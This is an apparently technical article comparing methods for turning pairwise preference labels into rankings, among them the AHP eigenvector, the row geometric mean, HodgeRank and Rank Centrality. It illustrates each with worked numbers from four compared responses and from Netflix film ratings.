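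Twenty judges' votes are harder to revise than one person's judgments, and *Decision-Making with the AHP* (Saaty, 2001) applies a looser standard to such data. For judgments, the weights must reproduce the matrix closely, and Saaty considers it meaningless to speak of priorities when the matrix is very inconsistent. For wins and losses in sport, a "weak" priority vector, which gives an order without close ratios, may be adequate. By that standard, the order A, B, C, D may be usable, but the numbers 0.42 and 0.31 mean little.

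### Big wins or bad losses?

One could also ask how much worse j is than i, rather than how much better i is than j. The answers fill the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The principal eigenvector of this new table, called the principal left eigenvector of the original matrix, gives high values to bad items, so one takes reciprocals to get weights. Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out in 1979 that this procedure is as justified as Saaty's, and that the two can rank items differently when there are four or more.

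They do so for the four responses. The inverted left eigenvector gives B a weight of 0.40 and A 0.36, so B comes first.

To see why, write v(i) for the weight from the inverted left eigenvector. It satisfies

λ/v(i) = Σ a(j,i)/v(j).

The large terms in this equation come from bad losses and lower an item's weight, whereas those in Saaty's equation come from big wins and raise it. A's loss to C now makes up 58% of the sum, while its 19–1 win over D makes up only 7%. In effect, Saaty's procedure takes an arithmetic mean of the opponents' estimates of an item's weight, and the reversed procedure takes a harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low values.

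Because of this asymmetry, swapping the winner and loser in every comparison does not necessarily reverse the ranking from Saaty's procedure. If all 120 labels were reversed, the procedure would give D 0.63, C 0.19, A 0.10 and B 0.09, so A would still rank ahead of B, as it does with the original labels. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing the labels reverses the ranking.

Csató gives an example with two judges who hold exactly opposite preferences about four options. If we combine their judgments first, they cancel out and all four options tie. But if we compute each judge's weights first, both sets of weights rank the second option above the first, so any reasonable way of combining them does too.

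It is not clear how much this matters in practice. Johnson, Beine and Wang generated 364 random six-item matrices and counted 164 changes of order between the two eigenvectors, but random matrices are far more inconsistent than careful judgments. Csató simulated 18 million matrices by perturbing consistent ones. The differences were smaller at low inconsistency but did not disappear below Saaty's limit. In one matrix of five options with a ratio of 0.078, the two eigenvectors gave opposite rankings, although the options were nearly tied, with all weights between 0.19 and 0.21. In another, with a ratio of 0.099, the eigenvectors disagreed about the best option even though the top option led by more than four percentage points in each.

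### The case for the geometric mean

A simple alternative is to multiply the n entries in each row, take the nth root, and scale the results to sum to one. These row geometric means minimise the sum of squared differences between the log judgments and the log weight ratios. Their logarithms are the HodgeRank scores.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal eigenvector | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
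| Inverted left eigenvector | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Row geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Reversing every judgment turns each row's geometric mean into its reciprocal, so the ranking reverses as it should and there is no need to choose between left and right eigenvectors. For A, B and C, the geometric mean lies between the two eigenvectors. This was typical in Csató's simulations, where the geometric mean was almost exactly halfway between them when the consistency ratio was below 0.1.

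Another problem with the eigenvector method is that raising a judgment in an item's favour can lower its rank, as *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (Csató and Petróczy, 2019) shows. In the paper's six-item example, raising the first item's ratio against the second from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the first item's weight and puts it behind the fifth. The change also helps items that beat the first, and in this example it helps them more. The geometric mean cannot produce such a reversal, because a higher entry raises the product of its own row and lowers only the product of the opponent's row. Csató and Petróczy found these reversals unusual even in heavily inconsistent random matrices.

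Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, add that raising all the judgments to the same power can change the eigenvector ranking. Squaring every judgment, for example, keeps them in the same order and keeps a consistent matrix consistent, but it can change which item has the largest eigenvector weight. The ranking by geometric means doesn't change, because the means rise to the same power and stay in the same order. The eigenvector ranking's sensitivity matters in practice because the numbers for verbal judgments are partly arbitrary, and nobody knows that "strongly better" means 5 rather than 4 or 7.

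Finally, the eigenvector can be inefficient, meaning that some other set of weights fits every judgment at least as well and at least one judgment better. There is then little reason to prefer the eigenvector's weights. The geometric mean avoids this problem on the log scale because it minimises the total squared error, and weights that fitted every judgment at least as well and one better would make that total smaller.

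The geometric mean still differs from Bradley-Terry. It puts A first because the 19–1 result remains the largest margin in the table after we take logarithms. With only three items, it gives exactly the same weights as both eigenvectors.

### Keeping judgments in order

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, object that the weights can fail to preserve the order of the judgments. They argue that if someone judges that one item dominates a second more strongly than a third dominates a fourth, the ratio of the first weight to the second should be larger than the ratio of the third to the fourth whenever possible.

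In one of their examples, the first of four options is judged 4 times as good as the third, and the third 5 times as good as the fourth. The eigenvector reverses the order of these two judgments, giving ratios of 3.83 and 3.39. Weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 would have kept all six judgments in order. The consistency ratio is only 0.05, so under Saaty's test the judgments need no revision. They also find five violations in Saaty's own example of national wealth. In a further example, no weights could preserve the order of the judgments, yet the consistency ratio is only 0.03. The ratio measures how far judgments are from exact multiplication, and it is evidently a poor guide to whether any weights can keep them in order.

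However, this is not a reason to switch to the geometric mean, which also puts the ratios in the wrong order in the four-option example (3.89 and 3.37). Bana e Costa and Vansnick acknowledge that their criticism applies to any method that does not build in the condition. The condition is also demanding if judgments are noisy. A judge who says 4 for one pair and 5 for another may well reverse them the next day, and a method that averages all the evidence will sometimes reverse them too.

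### Saaty's defence: indirect dominance

Saaty's main reply to advocates of other methods is that a priority vector should capture dominance rather than closeness to the judgments, since closeness can be measured in infinitely many ways, each with its own best weights. An item can dominate another directly or through a chain of intermediaries, and the strength of a chain is the product of its judgments. Squaring the matrix sums the strengths of all two-step chains between each pair of items, cubing it does the same for three-step chains, and so on. If we scale the row totals of each power to sum to one and average them across the powers, the average approaches the principal eigenvector as we include longer chains.

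Saaty and Hu (1998), in *Ranking by eigenvector versus other methods in the analytic hierarchy process*, go further and argue that only the eigenvector captures this transitivity and gives the correct ranking. They also show that two methods can nearly agree on every matrix in a hierarchy and still produce different overall rankings.

The derivation from powers is correct, but it does not establish that the eigenvector is the only reasonable choice. The same powers of the matrix lead to the left eigenvector if we take column totals instead of row totals, so indirect dominance gives no reason to count big wins more than bad losses. The geometric mean also uses indirect comparisons. Because a(j,k) is one over a(k,j), the ratio of two items' row geometric means equals

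[Π a(i,k) a(k,j)]^(1/n),

where the product runs over all n items k. This is the geometric mean of the chains from i to j through every item, with the direct judgment counted twice, once for k = i and once for k = j. For A against D, the chain through B gives 4.89, the chain through C gives 1, and the direct odds of 19 count twice, so the average is 6.5.

Both methods therefore combine direct and indirect evidence. The eigenvector adds up chains of every length, so a few large products can dominate, while the geometric mean multiplies the chains. Saaty also shows that answers can vary with a three-item matrix for which ordinary least squares, without logarithms, has more than one solution. This is a good argument against ordinary least squares, but logarithmic least squares always has a unique solution, which matches the eigenvector for three items.

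### When a new option reverses the ranking

The best-known objection to the analytic hierarchy process is rank reversal, in which adding or removing an option changes the order of the others. Belton and Gear raised it in 1983, and Dyer discussed it in 1990. Rank reversal has two possible causes, only one of which involves how the method calculates weights from a single matrix.

Without response D, the matrix for A, B and C gives B a weight of 0.44, A 0.30 and C 0.26, so adding D moves A from second to first. The row geometric mean produces the same change in ranking. Saaty noted in 1977 that removing an item from an inconsistent matrix does not redistribute its weight in proportion to the other items' weights. Removing the Soviet Union from the comparison of national wealth reduced the weight of the United States from 3.5 to 2.7 times Japan's.

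This kind of reversal is easy to defend, because the comparisons with D are new evidence about A and B, and a method that uses indirect evidence should be able to respond to them. A separate, reasonable objection is that A's 19–1 win counts for too much.

The reversal that Belton and Gear described is harder to defend, because it can happen even when every matrix is perfectly consistent. For example, say there are two equally important criteria and two options, X and Y. Y is four times as good as X on the first criterion, and X is three times as good as Y on the second. X's weights are 0.20 and 0.75, which average 0.475, and Y's are 0.80 and 0.25, which average 0.525, so Y ranks first. If Z, an exact copy of Y, is added, the weights under each criterion must again sum to one, so X gets 0.11 and 0.60, while Y and Z each get 0.44 and 0.20. X now ranks first with an average of 0.356, against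 0.322 for Y and Z, although the comparisons between X and Y haven't changed.

The reversal happens because the hierarchy rescales the options' weights under each criterion before adding them up. The copy reduces the weights of X and Y on both criteria, but Y loses the most on the criterion where it is strong. The eigenvector doesn't cause the reversal, since every method gives the same weights for consistent matrices like these.

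Saaty replies that rank reversal is sometimes right, because copies of an option, or "phantom" options planted among the others, can legitimately affect a choice. He cites Luce and Raiffa's warning that always preserving rank can give unreasonable results. The process therefore offers two modes. The distributive mode scales the weights under each criterion to sum to one, as above. The ideal mode instead divides the weights under each criterion by the best option's weight. In the example, X then scores 0.25 and 1, and Y scores 1 and 0.33, so Y wins with or without the copy. The ideal mode prevents reversals caused by copies, but not those caused by every new option. If a new option were twice as good as Y on the first criterion and the worst on the second, X's total would be 1.125 and Y's 0.83, so X would overtake Y.

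Multiplying the weights across criteria instead of adding them prevents all such reversals, because the ratio of X's score to Y's then depends only on the judged ratios between those two. Saaty rejects this with an example in dollars. Three options are worth $200, $300 and $500 on one criterion and $150, $50 and $100 on another, so the first two tie at $350 in total. The criteria's weights are proportional to their totals, $1,000 and $300. Adding the weighted shares reproduces the tie, at 0.269 each, whereas multiplying them puts the second option ahead, at 0.272 to 0.256.

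Adding is clearly right for amounts of money, but the example works only because the criterion weights come from the options' totals on each criterion. If someone adds a copy of the second option, the totals become $1,300 and $350, and the weights must change with them. If the weights stay at their old values, as they do when people judge the criteria separately, the first option scores 0.217 and the second 0.210, although each is still worth $350. To avoid this error, one has to update the weights whenever the set of options changes, or define them from the start in units that don't depend on which options are available.

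## How does HodgeRank separate a ranking from contradictions?

When judges have compared every pair equally often, HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the row geometric mean. It also works when some pairs are missing or have more labels than others, and it analyses the part of the data that the scores don't explain. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking alone gives an incomplete picture of the data and needs a "certificate of reliability" that measures the inconsistencies and shows where they lie. The name comes from Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, but on a comparison graph the method needs little more than linear algebra.

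### Margins as flows

Each line in the comparison graph is like a pipe, and the margin m(i,j) is the amount of water flowing through it from i to j. A negative margin means the water flows the other way, so m(j,i) = −m(i,j). Scores are like heights, and water flows downhill from winners to losers.

Any set of scores produces a flow called its gradient:

(grad s)(i,j) = s(i) − s(j).

A consistent table of margins is the gradient of some set of scores. To find out whether three items are consistent, we add up the margins on a walk around their triangle, which gives the curl:

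(curl m)(i,j,k) = m(i,j) + m(j,k) + m(k,i).

A gradient has no curl because its score differences add up to zero around any cycle. For A, B and C, the curl is 1.70, the logarithm of 5.5, which is the product of the odds around their cycle. Going around the cycle in the opposite direction changes only the sign of the curl.

### Fitting the scores

HodgeRank chooses the scores whose gradient is closest to the observed margins. It minimises

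Σ n(i,j) [s(i) − s(j) − m(i,j)]²,

summed over the compared pairs, where n(i,j) is again the number of comparisons between i and j. Squared error has a statistical justification too. As Tran notes, the result is the maximum likelihood estimate if the margins have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every item i

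Σ n(i,j) [s(i) − s(j) − m(i,j)] = 0,

summed over i's opponents. Writing N(i) for the total number of comparisons involving i, we can rearrange this as

N(i) s(i) − Σ n(i,j) s(j) = Σ n(i,j) m(i,j).

Each opponent j provides an estimate of i's score, s(j) + m(i,j), and the equation makes i's score the weighted average of these estimates.

Each item has one such equation. The matrix on the left, with N(i) on the diagonal and −n(i,j) elsewhere, is the graph Laplacian. If the comparison graph is connected, the equations determine the scores up to an additive constant, which we fix by making the scores sum to zero.

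HodgeRank solves a linear system, but people often group it with eigenvector methods, partly because Tran (2012) proved in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank* that it is a limiting case of one. Jiang and colleagues point out that even basic least-squares algorithms finish in a finite number of steps, whereas no eigenvalue algorithm can for general matrices larger than 4×4.

The system is especially easy to solve when every pair has been compared once. Then N(i) is n − 1 and all the weights are 1. Because the scores sum to zero, the scores of i's opponents add up to −s(i), so the left side is just n s(i) and

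s(i) = (1/n) Σ m(i,j).

An item's score is the average of its row in the table of margins, counting a zero for the item against itself. If the margins are logarithms of ratios, exponentiating this average gives the row geometric mean of the ratio matrix, a result that Tran credits to Crawford. The same formula applies to the four responses because each pair has 20 labels, so the weights are equal and cancel. A's margins of 0.201, −0.405 and 2.944 add up to 2.740, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.68. B scores 0.57, C −0.07 and D −1.18.

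When a pair is missing, a row average no longer works because it ignores the strength of the opponents an item met. If nobody had compared A with D, solving the Laplacian equations for the other five pairs would leave B at 0.57 and C at −0.07, but move A down to 0.15 and D up to −0.65. B would then come first by a wide margin, so A's first place depends entirely on its result against D.

Tran also shows that HodgeRank is additive. If two judges each compare every pair, averaging their margins and then computing scores gives the same result as computing scores for each judge and then averaging them. Two judges with exactly opposite margins therefore cancel out, unlike in Csató's example for the eigenvector method.

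### What the scores leave over

Subtracting the fitted score differences from the margins leaves a residual for each pair.

| Pair | Margin | Score difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A–C | −0.41 | 0.76 | −1.16 |
| A–D | 2.94 | 1.87 | 1.08 |
| B–C | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| B–D | 1.39 | 1.76 | −0.37 |
| C–D | 0.41 | 1.11 | −0.71 |

The equations for the scores require each response's weighted residuals to sum to zero. A's residuals, for example, are 0.09, −1.16 and 1.08, which cancel apart from rounding. As much residual flow enters each response as leaves it, so the flow only circulates and scores cannot explain any of it.

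Circulating flows come in two kinds. The curl part is a sum of flows that each run around a single triangle of compared items. The harmonic part also circulates, but it has zero curl on every triangle, so it appears only around longer loops that triangles do not fill. The Hodge decomposition theorem states that any table of margins splits in exactly one way into

margins = gradient part + curl part + harmonic part,

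and that the three parts are orthogonal. Orthogonal means that if we multiply two of the parts pair by pair, weight each product by n(i,j) and add up, we get zero. For the gradient part and the residual r, the sum over pairs is

Σ n(i,j) [s(i) − s(j)] r(i,j) = Σ s(i) [Σ n(i,j) r(i,j)],

and every bracket on the right is zero. As with the sides of a right-angled triangle, the squared sizes of the parts therefore add up to the squared size of the whole.

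If every pair has been compared, there is no harmonic part, because we can cut any longer loop into triangles. Okahara and colleagues give the dimension of the curl part in that case as (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for n items. With four items, the six margins have three dimensions of score differences and three of curl.

The squared margins of the four responses add up to 12.17. The gradient part accounts for 8.81, or 72%, and the curl part for 3.36, or 28%. Chance alone would produce some curl. The sampling variance of log-odds from w wins and l losses is roughly 1/w + 1/l, and by that estimate, judges with perfectly consistent underlying preferences would still produce a curl part of about 1.1 on average. The decomposition doesn't distinguish noise from real contradictions. If the inconsistency is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the part the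 scores leave out.

Later work builds the decomposition into the model itself. Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian model of win counts, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a neural network trained on preference labels.

### The largest curl has no cycle

On a complete graph with equal weights, there is a simple formula for the residuals in terms of triangles. Substituting the row averages for the scores gives

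r(i,j) = (1/n) Σ (curl m)(i,j,k),

summed over every third item k. A's residual against C, for example, is a quarter of the sum of the curls around A–C–B and A–C–D. It also follows that the squared curls add up to n times the squared residuals, so we can divide the curl part among the triangles.

| Triangle | Curl | Share of squared curl | Do the majorities form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.70 | 22% | Yes |
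| A, B, D | −1.36 | 14% | No |
| A, C, D | −2.94 | 65% | No |
| B, C, D | 0.12 | 0.1% | No |

The largest curl belongs to A, C and D. Their majorities agree on the order C, A, D, but the sizes of the margins conflict. C beat A at odds of 1.5, and A beat D at odds of 19, so C should have beaten D at odds of 28.5. The odds were 1.5, which is 19 times too low, so the size of the curl is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.94.

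Every circular triad has curl, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of rankings by AI judges, describes the curl component as the source of these triads. But a triangle can also have a lot of curl without being circular. Nearly four fifths of the squared curl here comes from triangles with a clear order, so a curl share of 28% doesn't mean that 28% of the preferences are cyclic. Finding the cycles also requires looking at the directions of the margins.

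### Contradictions around a hole

A harmonic part requires missing comparisons. Suppose judges have compared six pairs among five items, V, W, X, Y and Z, with these margins:

- W beats V by 1, V beats X by 1, and W beats X by 2.
- X beats Y by 3, Y beats Z by 3, and Z beats W by 3.

The only triangle, V, W and X, is consistent because going from W to X through V gives the same total as going directly. But the loop from W to X, Y, Z and back to W adds up to 11, whereas differences between scores would add up to 0. The flows into and out of each item balance, so HodgeRank gives all five items the same score. With no score differences and no inconsistent triangle, the entire table is harmonic.

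More comparisons among V, W and X would only measure their three margins more precisely. Those margins are already consistent, so the triangle has no contradiction to resolve, and repeating the comparisons adds no connection across the hole between W, X, Y and Z. If further labels confirm the margins, the harmonic part remains however many we collect.

A comparison of W with Y would close the hole by splitting the loop into two triangles. If W beats Y by t, the curl is 5 − t around W, X and Y, and 6 + t around W, Y and Z. These add up to 11 for any t, so the new comparison cannot remove the contradiction, but it can help locate it. If W beats Y by 5, for example, the first triangle is consistent and the whole contradiction lies among W, Y and Z.

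Jiang and colleagues call the curl part local inconsistency and the harmonic part global inconsistency. They suggest that when most of the inconsistency is local, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of items ranked far apart can be trusted. In their example, food lovers might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

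"Local" refers to triangles in the comparison graph, and the items in a triangle can be far apart in the ranking. In the example, the triangle with the largest curl includes D, which ranks far below the other items. On a complete graph, all inconsistency is curl by definition, so the lack of a harmonic part is not evidence that the broad order is right.

They also argue that harmonic parts are very unlikely, citing a theorem by Matthew Kahle about random graphs. The argument fits their Netflix data, in which only 0.22% of film pairs lack a comparison. But the range of densities they give for the exceptions looks wrong, because random graphs in that range are too sparse to have many loops.

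Harmonic parts are normal at somewhat higher densities. Take 1,000 items and 5,000 random pairs, so that each item is compared with ten others on average. The margins have 999 dimensions of score differences and 4,001 dimensions of inconsistency. Such a graph has only about 167 triangles, so at least about 3,800 of the 4,001 inconsistent dimensions are harmonic. Checking triangles would miss nearly all the contradictions in such data.

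Solving for the scores takes at most on the order of n³ operations, but isolating the curl part in an incomplete graph with many triangles can take on the order of n⁹. Sparse data require fewer operations.

### Choosing the margin

HodgeRank accepts any margins that change sign when we swap the items, and the choice of margin determines which differences between judges affect the result. If judges have rated the items, the average rating difference doesn't depend on how generous each judge is, because adding two points to all of one judge's ratings leaves it unchanged. The average log-ratio is unchanged when all of one judge's ratings are multiplied by the same positive number. A third option is to record only which item each judge rated higher, as plus or minus one. This removes any dependence on how judges use the scale, but it treats five stars against one the same as three stars against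 two.

With win counts, one can use log-odds or average the individual labels. If each label counts as plus one for the winner and minus one for the loser, the average is the share of judges who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. One could also keep only the majority result and give it a margin of plus or minus one. The three choices give different rankings of the four responses:

| Margin | A | B | C | D | Gradient share |
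|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −1.18 | 72% |
| Difference in shares | 0.200 | 0.250 | −0.025 | −0.425 | 75% |
| Majority winner, ±1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 50% |

Using differences in shares puts B first because, in a balanced design, the scores then depend only on win totals. Jiang and colleagues identify this case with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their positions on each ballot. Using only majority results leaves A, B and C tied, since each beat two opponents.

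The gradient shares are not comparable across margins. Four items in a perfect order, with every majority margin equal to one, would have a gradient share of only 83%. If A beats B by one and B beats C by one, consistent scores would make A beat C by two, but here A beats C by only one.

Log-odds are the natural choice if the underlying preferences follow Bradley-Terry, because the expected margins are exact score differences. But a unanimous result makes the log-odds infinite. If A had beaten D by 20 to 0, A's row average would also be infinite, although its Bradley-Terry score would still be finite.

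The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number c to both counts:

m(i,j) = log [(w(i,j) + c) / (w(j,i) + c)].

A 20–0 result then has a margin of 5.3 if c is 0.1, 3.7 if c is 0.5, and 3.0 if c is 1. A's score changes by a quarter of any change in this margin, so raising c from 0.1 to 1 would lower the score by more than half a point. If we smooth every pair in the actual labels, A stays ahead of B with c at 0.5 or 1, but B leads narrowly with c at 2.

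The problem arises because lopsided results have the largest but least certain log-odds. The approximate sampling variance is 1.05 for the 19–1 result and 0.20 for the 11–9 result, yet HodgeRank gives both the same weight because each has 20 labels. Jiang and colleagues allow weights other than the number of comparisons. Weighting each pair by the reciprocal of its variance gives scores of 0.54 for B, 0.33 for A, −0.04 for C and −0.82 for D. This seems the better choice for win counts, and it removes A's lead without changing the margins.

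The preprint by Jiang and colleagues also describes minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones, so that outliers have less influence. For the four responses, this keeps A ahead of B by exactly the observed 0.20 and matches C's margin over D, but leaves large errors in A's results against both C and D. The remaining score differences are not unique, because the method can match B's margin over C, match B's margin over D, or compromise between them, with the same total error. Robustness to outliers helps little when there are only six margins and it is unclear which are outliers.

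### Six films on Netflix

Jiang and colleagues tested HodgeRank on Netflix customers' film ratings from 1999 to 2005. Some films' average ratings drifted up or down over those 74 months, which makes a simple average misleading if people rated different films at different times. The researchers therefore compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They reported results for six films rated in every month and used scores from an online directory of film reviews as a reference.

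| Film | Review score | Mean rating | HodgeRank, rating differences | HodgeRank, difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 85 | 3.87 | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| *Witness* | 77 | 3.86 | 0.217 | 0.107 |
| *October Sky* | 76 | 3.93 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| *The Waterboy* | 66 | 3.38 | −0.464 | −0.252 |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 65 | 3.71 | −0.031 | −0.012 |
| *Dune* | 44 | 3.49 | −0.183 | −0.092 |

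Their cyclicity ratio is the squared size of the residual divided by the squared size of the margins. It was 0.30% for differences in shares, 0.77% for rating differences and 1.15% for log-ratios of ratings. They left out log-odds, which gave rather poor results. The same ratio for the four responses is 28%, so the film margins are very close to consistent.

The researchers prefer the scores from differences in shares because these have the lowest cyclicity ratio. They add that this ranking predicts the review scores better than mean ratings do, which is true by only one pair of films. Of the 15 pairs, mean ratings order four differently from the reviews, and HodgeRank with differences in shares orders three differently. HodgeRank with rating differences orders only two differently, despite its higher cyclicity ratio. Six films are too few to show which margin is better, and reviewers may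 have liked *The Waterboy* more than customers did.

A low cyclicity ratio also doesn't guarantee that every part of the order is reliable. Individual pairs can be checked by dividing a triangle's curl by three times the score difference between two of its items. The factor of three is needed because a lone triangle's inconsistency is spread evenly over its three sides. If this relative curl is larger than 1 in absolute value, the inconsistency outweighs the score difference. Only two values exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both concerned *Witness* and *October Sky*. Those films' scores differ by 0.004, so even a tiny contradiction is enough to put their order in doubt.

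The same check on the log-odds scores of the four responses gives the pair A and B values of 5.0 and 4.0 in the two triangles that contain it. The pair A and C has a value of 1.3 in the triangle with D. All other values are below 1, including all those for pairs that include D.

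## Can an eigenvector recover Bradley-Terry scores from noisy, sparse labels?

Saaty's eigenvector put A first largely because of A's odds of 19 against D. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) takes scores from the eigenvector of a different matrix, whose entries are based on shares of wins. These shares never exceed 1, so one lopsided result cannot dominate. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the scores approach the true ones as labels accumulate, even when most pairs have no labels.

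### A random walk towards winners

A random walk moves between items. At each step it picks one of the current item's opponents at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. Otherwise it stays where it is. The walk tends to move from losers to winners, and an item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

Let d be the largest number of opponents that any item has, and p(j,i) the observed share of comparisons that j won against i. The probability of moving from i to j is

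P(i→j) = p(j,i)/d,

and the marker stays at i with whatever probability is left. The long-run shares q satisfy

q(i) = Σ q(j) P(j→i),

summed over all items, including i itself. So q is an eigenvector of the matrix of moves, with eigenvalue 1, and power iteration finds it.

To see why these shares recover the Bradley-Terry worths, suppose that the observed shares equal the model's probabilities exactly, so p(j,i) = π(j)/(π(i) + π(j)). If the marker is at each item with probability proportional to its worth, the flow from i to j is proportional to

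π(i) P(i→j) = π(i) π(j) / (d [π(i) + π(j)]).

Swapping i and j leaves the right side unchanged, so as much probability flows from i to j as flows back. This condition is called detailed balance. Every item then gains as much probability as it loses at each step, so the shares stay the same. If the comparison graph is connected, no other set of shares stays the same. Missing pairs don't upset the balance, because they add no flow in either direction.

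Each of the four responses has three opponents, so we divide the shares of wins by three:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.633 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.017 |
| B | 0.183 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| C | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.483 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.217 |

If the marker is equally likely to start anywhere, the probabilities after one step are 0.317 for A, 0.333 for B, 0.242 for C and 0.108 for D. These depend only on the win totals. Later steps give more weight to wins over responses that the marker visits often. The final shares are 0.332 for A, 0.374 for B, 0.218 for C and 0.076 for D, and the probabilities are within 0.003 of these after four steps. Bradley-Terry gives the same order, B, A, C, D, and its maximum likelihood worths, scaled to sum to one, are close to the final shares, at 0.337 for A, 0.377 for B, 0.205 for C and 0.080 for D.

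Rearranging the equation for q shows why A no longer comes first:

q(i) = Σ q(j) p(i,j) / Σ p(j,i),

where both sums run over i's opponents. Wins over often-visited opponents raise the top of the fraction, and losses raise the bottom. A's win over D supplies 20% of the top for A, whereas it supplied 55% of A's sum under Saaty's method.

The observed labels do not satisfy detailed balance. Net probability flows from A to C, from C to B, and from B to A, so the marker tends to circle in that order. The long-run shares still exist, but they are a compromise between results that no single set of worths could produce.

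### The difference from PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, also uses a random walk. An imaginary surfer follows links from page to page and occasionally jumps to a random page, and the pages visited most often rank highest. The surfer is equally likely to follow each link on the current page, so the probabilities of following them add up to the same total however many links there are.

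Doing the same with preference labels would mean dividing each item's outgoing weights by their own total instead of by d. The marker would then move at every step, and under exact Bradley-Terry probabilities its long-run shares would be proportional to

π(i) Σ p(k,i),

which is an item's worth multiplied by the sum of its opponents' chances of beating it. For the four responses, the shares become 0.29 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.14 for D. The weakest response almost doubles its share because the marker no longer rests at the strong ones.

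When every pair has labels and the model holds, this only compresses the scores. But when some items have more opponents than others, it inflates those items' scores, and more labels for the same pairs do not help. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items, each with about 60 opponents. The errors of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood were nearly identical and shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels per pair. The errors of several similar random walks, simple win shares and Saaty's eigenvector did not vanish as labels were added. With exact odds for every pair, Saaty's matrix would be consistent and its eigenvector correct, so its remaining error must come from the missing pairs.

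The version that divides by each item's own total did better on an online poll about which of 67 political figures and groups had the worst year in Washington. When the researchers deleted pairs at random, its ranking changed about as little as those of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood. But they compared each method only with its own ranking on the full data, so the test measured stability rather than accuracy.

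In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models compare homeless households in pairs to decide who should get scarce housing first. They cite the guarantees for Rank Centrality, but describe dividing each household's outgoing weights by their own total instead of a constant shared by all households. The guarantees don't cover that version. The effect on the order was probably modest, because they sampled each pair with probability 0.4, so households had similar numbers of opponents. Dividing each item's long-run share by its total outgoing weight, then rescaling, recovers the Rank Centrality scores. Accelerated Spectral Ranking, which Fang and colleagues describe, deliberately uses a similar division and correction because the random walk converges faster when it stays in place less often.

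### Repeating the walk gives maximum likelihood

Maystre and Grossglauser, in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, show that the maximum likelihood worths are also the long-run shares of a random walk. At the maximum, expected wins equal observed wins:

Σ w(i,j) = Σ [w(i,j) + w(j,i)] π(i) / [π(i) + π(j)].

Collecting i's wins on the left and its losses on the right gives

Σ w(i,j) π(j) / [π(i) + π(j)] = Σ w(j,i) π(i) / [π(i) + π(j)].

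The left side is the flow into i from opponents it has beaten, and the right side is the flow out to opponents that have beaten it. The marker therefore moves from j to i at the rate

w(i,j) / [π(i) + π(j)],

the number of times i beat j, discounted by their combined worth. Solving the same equation for the π(i) outside the brackets gives Newman's iteration.

The rates depend on worths that we don't yet know. Maystre and Grossglauser's Luce Spectral Ranking starts by treating all worths as equal, so the rates are the win counts. If every compared pair has the same number of labels, it is equivalent to Rank Centrality. Otherwise the two differ, because Rank Centrality uses shares of wins, so it treats a 3–2 result like a 60–40 one. Luce Spectral Ranking gives the 60–40 result twenty times as much weight, as the likelihood equation implies.

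We can then put the resulting shares into the discounts and compute new shares. If we keep repeating this, the shares converge to the maximum likelihood worths from any positive starting values. For the four responses, one repetition gives 0.339, 0.376, 0.206 and 0.079, which match maximum likelihood to two decimal places. The equivalence depends on Luce's choice axiom, and Thurstone's model has no such random walk.

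The random walk breaks down in the same cases as maximum likelihood. If an item has won all its comparisons, the marker never leaves it, so that item gets a share of 1 and all others get 0. This corresponds to an infinite Bradley-Terry score. The marker can travel from any item to any other exactly when Ford's condition holds, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other.

Even when the condition holds, items with few labels can get extreme scores. In data from the 2002 NASCAR season, Rank Centrality put the drivers P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one race. Negahban and colleagues suggest smoothing the win counts by adding a constant, as with HodgeRank's log-odds, with 1 as a reasonable default.

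### Why about n log n labels?

If pairs are chosen at random, connecting n items takes about (n log n)/2 pairs. For 1,000 items, that is about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Even with that many, one item on average has no comparisons, and no method can rank such an item. A designed set of 999 pairs could connect all the items, so the log factor is partly a result of choosing pairs at random.

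For random pairs, Negahban and colleagues bound the error of Rank Centrality. Suppose each item has about m opponents, each compared pair has k labels, and the largest worth is b times the smallest. Then, for a constant C, the relative error in the worths is at most

8C b^(5/2) √(log n / (km)),

with probability at least 1 − 10n^(−C/8), provided that m and km are large enough. The product km is the number of labels per item, so quadrupling the labels halves the bound.

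The bound is much more useful for showing how the error scales than for planning how much data to collect. With C = 8, the theorem requires at least 640 log n opponents per item. For 1,000 items, that is more than 4,400 opponents each, when only 999 are possible. The simulations with 400 items show that the method works with far fewer.

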